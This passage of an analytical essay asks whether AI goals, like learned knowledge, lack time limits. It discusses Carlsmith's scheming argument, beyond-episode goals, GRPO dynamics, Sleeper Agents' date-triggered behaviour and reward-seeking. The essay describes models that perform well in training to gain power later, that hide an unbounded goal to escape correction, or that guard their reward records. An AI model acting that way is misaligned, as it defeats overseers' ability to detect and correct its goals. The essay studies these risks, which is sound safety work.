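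A date in the prompt may also fail to change a model's writing style. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the publication date, and asked it to continue in the same style. A separate model, trained to date prose, estimated when the real passages and GPT-4o's continuations were written. The estimates peaked in the early twentieth century for the real passages and in the twenty-first for the continuations. Showing GPT-4o 20 passages instead of one didn't help.

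Underwood and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller version of GPT-4o on about 2,000 passages from the period, and the estimated dates of its output became almost indistinguishable from those of the real books. The same was true of GPT-1914, a 774-million-parameter model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914. Fine-tuning may have worked here, unlike the attempt to move OLMo2's verbs into the past, because the text really was old. Human experts were better at telling the difference. When they had to pick the authentic passage from four, they chose it 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model's version 30% of the time, and ordinary GPT-4o's 10% of the time.

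A date label also affects behaviour unrelated to time, though not in a useful way. Many providers insert today's date into a hidden system prompt. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on standard tests, varying only that date across every day of 2024. Scores differed between the best and worst days by up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 14 on mathematics problems.

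Scores showed no consistent trend over the year, and a date that helped one model was as likely to hurt another. Rewording the system prompt caused about as much variation as changing the date, so Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspect that models are sensitive to any change in the prompt. To tell whether a label has changed what a model takes the current date to be, a researcher therefore has to check whether the output moved towards the label's date, not just whether it changed. The year OLMo2 stated did move towards it, but its verbs mostly did not.

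## Whether the finding about knowledge carries over to goals

A model trained on undated text often learns who held an office without reliably learning when. Models might learn goals the same way. If training rewards a model only for what it achieves within ten minutes, the model might still learn a goal that extends beyond ten minutes, because nothing in training marked the limit. No published experiment appears to test this directly. The argument for it is by analogy, and some parts are much stronger than others.

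Here, a goal is an outcome that a model's choices consistently favour, even when reaching it takes different actions in different situations. The argument applies only to models that have goals in this sense, and it is debatable how far current models do.

### Episodes and beyond-episode goals

Carlsmith (2023) asks in *Scheming AIs* how likely training is to produce a schemer, a model that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems. A schemer needs a goal that covers outcomes after the episode, because otherwise later power would be of no use to it.

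Carlsmith defines the episode as the stretch of time after an action within which training directly penalises a model for ignoring the consequences. If a training run lasts from 1 January to 1 July, the episode can't exceed six months, because nothing that happens after that date can affect the weight updates. It can also be far shorter. A beyond-episode goal concerns outcomes after the episode ends. For example, if training rewards a model for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes, getting as many coins as possible in that time is a within-episode goal, while getting as many as possible over all time is a beyond-episode goal.

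Developers may use "episode" for something else, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. Carlsmith's example of how the two can differ is an agent that each day either takes 1 point for itself or passes 10 points to the next day's agent. If each day is a separate episode, training should teach the agent to take the point. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues (2020), simple policy-gradient methods, which make an action more likely when a high reward follows it, did teach this. Q-learning, which keeps a running average of the reward for each action, sometimes taught the opposite, and some agents passed the points on almost 90% of the time. An agent that usually passes points on also usually receives 10 from the day before, and the running average credits those points to the current day's choice, which in effect joins the days into one episode.

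The definition counts only consequences that have already happened. If a supervisor rewards a decision this week because it seems likely to raise profits next year, those profits lie outside the episode, even though the reward favours a model that pursues them. One reader objected that the concept of the episode is confused and that some of Carlsmith's conclusions about the likelihood of beyond-episode goals depend on it. The objection is somewhat persuasive in this case, because a supervisor's forecasts of later outcomes can put direct pressure on the model even though the outcomes themselves, by definition, do not.

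For language models, an episode usually means one response, which ends when the model produces a special end-of-output token (*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, 2026). *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) defines the horizon as the largest number of tokens the model may generate. Carlsmith instead defines an episode by calendar time. Carlsmith points out that a model might learn a limit in whatever units its training supplies, such as a budget of 100 clicks or keystrokes, and that nobody knows how such a limit would translate into hours or years once the model acts in the outside world. Carlsmith thinks this makes beyond-episode goals more likely, because a goal is within the episode only if it stays within a particular span of calendar time.

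### Why a goal might have no limit

Carlsmith's basic reason to expect beyond-episode goals is that goals have no time limits by default. On this view, making a model indifferent to everything after a certain point takes extra work, which developers may not know how to do. For example, a model that learns to solve mathematics problems might learn the goal "solve the problem I've been given". Even if training allows only five minutes per problem, a solution in the sixth minute would still satisfy that goal.

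But Carlsmith also gives reasons for doubt. Training puts no direct pressure on a model to have a beyond-episode goal, and penalises the goal whenever it leads the model to give up reward now for later gains. Suppose the mathematics model spends its five minutes writing a letter urging future mathematicians to work on the problem, because it calculates that this makes an eventual solution more likely. It earns no reward, so training makes that choice less likely.

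Developers can also create such conflicts deliberately, by offering the coin-collecting model a chance to give up coins now for more coins after the episode and training it to refuse. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this while a model doesn't yet understand that it is in training. Whether it works well enough depends on how varied the tests are and how far a model can fall short of the maximum reward before training changes it.

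A goal can also stay within the episode without any time limit. For example, a model might have the goal of answering honestly. Honesty is a property of the answer, so nothing that happens afterward affects whether the model met the goal. Carlsmith counts this as a within-episode goal even though it involves no discounting and no date. So it matters whether the goal concerns future outcomes at all, as well as whether training taught the model a limit.

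### The argument by analogy

Carlsmith doesn't base the suggestion on experiments with dated text. Those experiments could support it through the following argument:

1. Networks tie knowledge to time only when training supplies a temporal signal.
2. Networks learn goals by the same kind of process as knowledge.
3. Training rarely marks the point at which outcomes stop counting.
4. So the goals that networks learn have no time limit.

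The evidence supports only a weaker form of the premise about knowledge, since ordinary text can supply the signal without timestamps. Ordinary text also contains a lot of information about how long goals last. People write about meeting a deadline on Friday, winning this season's title or leaving money to their grandchildren. By the time reinforcement learning starts, a model has probably learned a lot about which goals usually have time limits, just as it has learned when many politicians held office.

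Pretraining and reinforcement learning both adjust weights in small steps, so the premise about the learning process is true of the algorithm. But they give very different feedback. In pretraining, sentences that name different teams for the same player raise the loss, and a date can resolve the conflict. Reinforcement learning scores what the model did, so two models with different goals get the same score if they do the same thing. A goal without a time limit therefore needn't cause any conflict, and if it doesn't, adding a limit wouldn't raise the reward.

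Training can limit how long a model works, but such limits don't set a point after which outcomes stop counting. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes one method that gives no reward to any response above a certain number of tokens, and another that states a token budget in the prompt and penalises the model for missing it. A model trained in either way could still care about what happens after it stops working, just as a builder whose contract ends in June may want the house to stand for a century.

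Training also doesn't usually teach a model to prefer early results. Reinforcement learning often multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its full value. But when a program checks a language model's final result, the reward comes only at the end and γ is typically 1, according to *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026). A reward on the last step then counts as much as one on the first. Anything after the last step is ignored, but this rarely matters in training. A school mathematics problem, for example, has no consequences after the answer.

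### What rewards can and can't separate

The reward itself can act as a mark, but only in some situations. Suppose a model chooses between two actions, A and B, each of which yields some units during the episode and some after it. Training rewards only the units yielded during the episode. A model with a bounded goal counts only those units, while a model with an unbounded goal counts all units equally.

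| Situation | Action | Units within the episode | Units later | Value under the bounded goal | Value under the unbounded goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | A | 10 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| No conflict | B | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Conflict | A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Conflict | B | 8 | 30 | 8 | 38 |

When there is no conflict, both goals favour A, so the two models act identically and earn the same reward. No amount of such training can distinguish them, because the reward carries no information about the goal's horizon, just as a date doesn't help a predictor if the answer never varies with it. When there is a conflict, the bounded goal favours A and the unbounded goal favours B. Rewarding A then works against the unbounded goal, although neither the prompt nor the reward mentions a date.

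An equation in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how quickly such a difference could spread. It describes GRPO, a common algorithm that samples a group of responses to the same prompt and makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If a behaviour appears in a fraction π of the responses and has an average advantage Ā, each batch changes the logarithm of its weight by

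Δθ = κη × π × Ā,

where κη is a constant of the training set-up.

Suppose the goal varies between responses, with 30% pursuing the bounded goal and 70% the unbounded one. With no conflict, every response earns 10, all the advantages are zero, and the split stays at 30/70. In the conflict, the average reward is 8.6 and the standard deviation is 0.92, so the advantage is +1.53 for the bounded goal and −0.65 for the unbounded one. The log-odds of the bounded goal then rise by about 0.92 κη per batch. If only 1% of the responses had pursued the bounded goal, the rise would have been 0.20 κη, so training corrects a nearly universal unbounded goal slowly at first. If none had, there would have been no bounded responses to reinforce.

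When rewards are neutral, a model's behaviour depends heavily on its starting point. *Beam Model Technical Report* found that a model's behaviour before reinforcement learning helps to predict its behaviour afterwards, although some behaviours became far more or less common when the reward favoured or penalised them. A goal's horizon could therefore come largely from pretraining and instruction tuning. Training order also left a mark that survived 30 passes of mixed training. This is another reason to think that later training may leave traces of earlier training in place when nothing rewards their removal, though that mark concerned facts rather than goals.

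An unbounded goal could also become more common during training because it accompanies something else that earns reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a model on school mathematics problems with GRPO and tracked its internal features, which are patterns of activation identified by a separate network. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether it became stronger or weaker. For instance, if responses that pursued an unbounded goal were also more persistent on hard problems, training might make both traits more common, even if no later outcome affected the reward.

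Even a conflict only roughly separates the two goals, because a model could also count later units at a reduced weight *w*. Action B is then worth 8 + 30*w*, and the model prefers A when *w* is below 2/30, or about 0.067. Rewarding A discourages weights above that but has no effect on smaller ones. To rule out a weight of 0.001, B would have to offer more than 2,000 later units. A model with a very small weight could therefore pass every ordinary test and still give up reward when enough later units were at stake. The test also depends on when the later units arrive. If they arrive ten years after the episode, it can't detect a goal that extends only one year ahead.

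The test can also fail because a model may have a reason to hide its goal, whereas a model that names the wrong football club has no comparable reason to hide its error. Suppose a model with an unbounded goal understands that it is in training, and that choosing B would lead training to change its goal, losing it 100 later units. Choosing A is then worth 10 + 100 units, and choosing B only 38. The model chooses A, so training again can't distinguish it from a model with a bounded goal. Carlsmith gives this as the reason deliberate conflicts work less well once a model understands its situation.

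At that point, if a model with a flawed short-term goal would get more reward by acting well for strategic reasons, training could in principle lengthen the goal's horizon until the goal motivated that strategy. Carlsmith doubts that this is easy, because training moves in small steps and each step would have to raise the reward. For example, extending a model's curiosity from five minutes to six probably wouldn't turn it into a schemer. But Carlsmith doesn't rule it out. If it happened, the longer horizon would come from the reward, not from a missing signal about time.

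### Agents with and without a clock

Simulated agents offer a closer parallel than dated text does. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) compared agents that received the remaining time as an input with agents that didn't. In the paper's simplest task, the agent can stay where it is for no reward or jump for a reward of 1. Once it jumps, it is trapped and loses 1 point on every remaining step. With ten steps, jumping on the last one earns 1 point, and jumping on the first earns 1 − 9 = −8. An agent that knows the remaining time can learn to wait nine steps and then jump. Without that input, the agent can't tell the last step from the first, so its best option is never to jump.

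The same difference appeared in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. When the agent received the remaining time as an input, it learned to throw itself forward and fall just before the episode ended, which gained some extra distance. The fall would have ruined its progress if the episode had continued, so this is a clear case of behaviour that gives no weight to anything after the episode.

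So far this supports the analogy, but the agents without a clock didn't behave as if time were unlimited. Their estimates of future reward were averages, much like the undated model's 60/40 split between two teams. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step for 1,000 steps. The reward still to come falls from 1,000 to zero, and an agent that can't tell the steps apart does best with a single estimate of about 500. Pardo and colleagues found this pattern in a pole-balancing task. The agents with a clock learned that the expected reward falls as time runs out, and the agents without one learned a constant, which is wrong at most steps but still finite.

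Pardo and colleagues had to change the training to get behaviour suited to an unlimited task. When an episode hit its time limit, they added an estimate of the reward that would have followed, so the algorithm no longer treated the limit as the end of the task. Hopper then learned from episodes of only 200 steps to keep hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In this case the unlimited objective required the extra work, the reverse of Carlsmith's account of defaults.

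These experiments are limited evidence about goals. A robot that hops for two hours may only have learned a good rule for the next hop and applied it repeatedly, so its hopping doesn't show that it gives up anything now to cover more distance later. The agents were also small networks trained from scratch, with none of a language model's knowledge of deadlines. And a language model always has a rough measure of elapsed time, because it processes the whole response it has written so far. Pardo and colleagues note that elapsed time is enough if the time limit never changes.

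### A date is not a deadline

Pardo's experiments used the time remaining as the signal, while most of the knowledge experiments used a calendar year. The two are easy to confuse when drawing the analogy. Let *u*(*t*, *d*) be the weight that a model acting on date *t* gives to an outcome *d* days later. A goal is indexed to a date if *u* changes with *t*. It is bounded in time if *u* is zero once *d* exceeds some limit.

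A goal can be indexed to a date without being bounded in how far ahead it looks, and vice versa. A model might pursue a goal only during 2026 but, while it does, favour whatever brings the most benefit over all later years. Another model might, on any date, try to finish its current task within the hour and give no weight to anything afterwards. A prefix such as "year: 2014" indicated which year's facts T5 should give. If the same method worked on goals, it would presumably determine which goal a model pursues in 2014, without necessarily changing how far into the future that goal reaches.

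One can repair the analogy by replacing dates with delays, so that the claim becomes that goals have no time limit unless training contains information about when outcomes stop mattering. This version is more relevant, but the timestamp experiments don't directly support it, because they didn't vary how far ahead an outcome lay. Pardo's results support part of it, since the agents couldn't adapt to the end of an episode without some way of telling when it would come.

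Even if training never rewards a model for representing a time limit, it doesn't necessarily discourage one, so the model could still acquire a limit from pretraining or by chance. It is plausible that training favours simpler goals and that "collect coins" is simpler than "collect coins until ten minutes have passed", which would support the analogy. But nobody has measured how simple either goal is inside a network. Carlsmith doubts a similar argument from simplicity because it isn't clear that "five minutes" is meaningfully simpler than "a month".

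### A default horizon

A model trained without timestamps picks up a default present from its training text. Similarly, a goal with no explicit time limit might get a default horizon from the typical length of the model's training tasks or from what people write about similar goals. For a model trained to answer customers' questions, that horizon might be the end of the conversation.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for such a default. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, thousands of prompts that asked for a choice between a nearer and a more distant option. Many prompts included a time horizon, from seconds to centuries, and others included none. The activations for stated horizons formed clusters ordered by the length of the horizon. The activations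 for prompts with no horizon lay apart from these clusters at the end of the user's message, but lined up with them a few tokens later, at the marker that opens the model's reply. The model therefore seems to process a question with no horizon much as if it had one.

The model's default is patient but not unlimited. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also used a standard questionnaire that offers a smaller sum now or a larger one later. Psychologists usually describe the answers with the formula

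*V* = *r* / (1 + *kt*),

where *r* is the later sum, *t* is the delay in days and *k* measures impatience. The human comparison group had a *k* of about 0.013, so $100 in 100 days was worth about $43 to them now. The models had values below 0.005. With a *k* of 0.004, the same $100 is worth about $71. An agent with no time preference at all would value it at $100.

Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, shifted this kind of preference in the larger Qwen3-32B. They had the model process short-term and long-term answers to 400 questions, such as "what we can deliver in the next 30 days" and "what position we want in 10 years". The difference between the average activations for the two kinds of answer gave them a direction. They then asked the model to advise a user who could take one sum now or a larger one after a delay of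 between an hour and ten years, and added the direction to the activations, or subtracted it, as the model answered:

| Change to the activations | Later sum needed to match the immediate one | Share of answers that chose the later sum |
|---|---|---|
| Strong push towards the short term | 8.34 times as large | 36.3% |
| None | 2.67 times as large | 54.7% |
| Strong push towards the long term | 1.12 times as large | 80.4% |

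Random directions of the same size had smaller effects, with no consistent sign. So the model has an internal state that affects how it weighs delay, and without intervention that state is between the extremes. Qwen3's developers presumably didn't label its training text with time horizons, which suggests that ordinary training supplied enough information about them. But long-term answers also tend to be more abstract and less urgent, and Mráz and Shenk warn that the direction may mix these qualities with time. The two Qwen3 studies share an author, so they aren't fully independent.

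More importantly, good advice about a user's money should depend on delay, because of interest and the risk that the payment never comes. A model could give that advice without having any goal of its own for the money. The results make a default horizon plausible for judgements about other people's choices, but they don't show what default, if any, applies to a goal learned through reinforcement learning.

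A default horizon could also be long. Carlsmith suspects that training on month-long episodes makes beyond-episode goals more likely than training on five-minute episodes, partly because the model gets more practice at reasoning about distant consequences. He also describes a vaguer intuition, which he admits is hard to justify, that a model used to looking a year ahead is more likely to start looking ahead indefinitely. Whether episodes last five minutes or a month, training cannot directly penalise a model for ignoring what happens to distant galaxies in five trillion years. If models do inherit their horizons from their tasks, longer tasks would lengthen the default gradually, so it would be wrong to describe the default as "no time limit".

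### When a label changes only what the model says

Developers could try to supply the missing signal by writing a limit into training or the prompt, such as "only results before Friday count", but the model might learn to repeat the limit without acting on it. Telling OLMo2 the current year changed the year it stated, but its verb tenses mostly stayed near the old default. Similarly, a model could describe its goal with one time horizon and make choices that fit another.

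Rios-Sialer and colleagues found a failure of this kind. They offered Qwen3-4B a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, and gave it a deadline. When the deadline was between one and five years away, only the six-month option could pay out in time, but the model still chose the ten-year option 47% to 53% of the time. Its choice depended mainly on the order of the options, and the size of the larger sum made almost no difference. The deadline was easy to find in the model's activations but had little influence on its answer.

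This seems to be mostly a weakness of smaller models. Of the 30 models tested, only commercial ones such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude family kept to the deadline 95% to 100% of the time. The smaller Claude models appeared to use a simple two-way rule that failed at longer horizons. A capable model can therefore follow a time limit in a prompt, at least in a short question about money.

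A model can follow a user's deadline without having a bounded goal. A model whose own goal had no limit could answer every one of these questions correctly, because doing so wouldn't interfere with that goal. To learn about the goal, a researcher would have to test the model where the right answer conflicts with an unbounded goal, as in the conflict between A and B, and would also need some assurance that the model wasn't choosing A for strategic reasons.

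### Behaviour that depends on the date

The nearest evidence about behaviour, as opposed to knowledge, comes from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), which showed that models can be trained to act differently depending on the year stated in the prompt. This extends the finding about knowledge by showing that training can tie behaviour to a date as well. But the year only selects which behaviour appears, and a model whose behaviour changes with the year could have a goal that ends with each response, one that covers the next century, or no goal at all.

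In December 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that a model fine-tuned on archaic bird names began to act as if it were living in the nineteenth century, even on subjects unrelated to birds. A narrow cue about time can thus change the period a model assumes it is in by default, along with much of its behaviour. This makes it more plausible that subtle cues in training could also set how far ahead a model looks by default. However, the experiment changed only the period the model seemed to be in, which is separate from how far ahead it looked, since someone in 1850 could plan for the next day or the next hundred years.

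A third line of work concerns which traits spread during reinforcement learning. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 3 December 2026) sets out a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common.

*Physics of RL*, a forum post with a toy model of such pressures, puts forward the hypothesis that more varied training makes a model more likely to seek reward. If a model reasons about reward in a fraction *p* of its attempts, its expected reward in an environment is

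*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *l*,

where *s* is its average reward when it reasons this way and *l* is its average when it relies on skills specific to that environment. In a single environment, *l* can catch up with *s* before *p* has grown much. With many environments, what the model learns about seeking reward carries over from one to the next, and the specific skills hardly do, so *p* can grow even from a very low starting point. The post assumes that seeking reward is useful at first and carries over well, and its author calls several of the simplifications unrealistic. One commenter on *Physics of RL* suggested that the model should also include the cost of learning each skill.

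By the same reasoning, training on tasks of different lengths counts against goals tied to one particular duration. But it doesn't distinguish a goal that ends with each task from one that never ends, unless some tasks also force a choice between the present and the future. Suppose a model trains on tasks that last five minutes, an hour and a day. The goal "collect coins for five minutes" fails on the longer tasks. "Collect coins" works on all three, but so does the bounded goal "collect coins until the task ends".

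A model that seeks reward can likewise have either kind of horizon. If it wants a high score on the current episode, it has no reason to care what happens afterwards. But Carlsmith describes a variant in which the model wants the number recorded as its reward never to change. Developers could teach a model this goal if they sometimes go back and correct the scores of past episodes, and the model would have a reason to protect the database of scores indefinitely.
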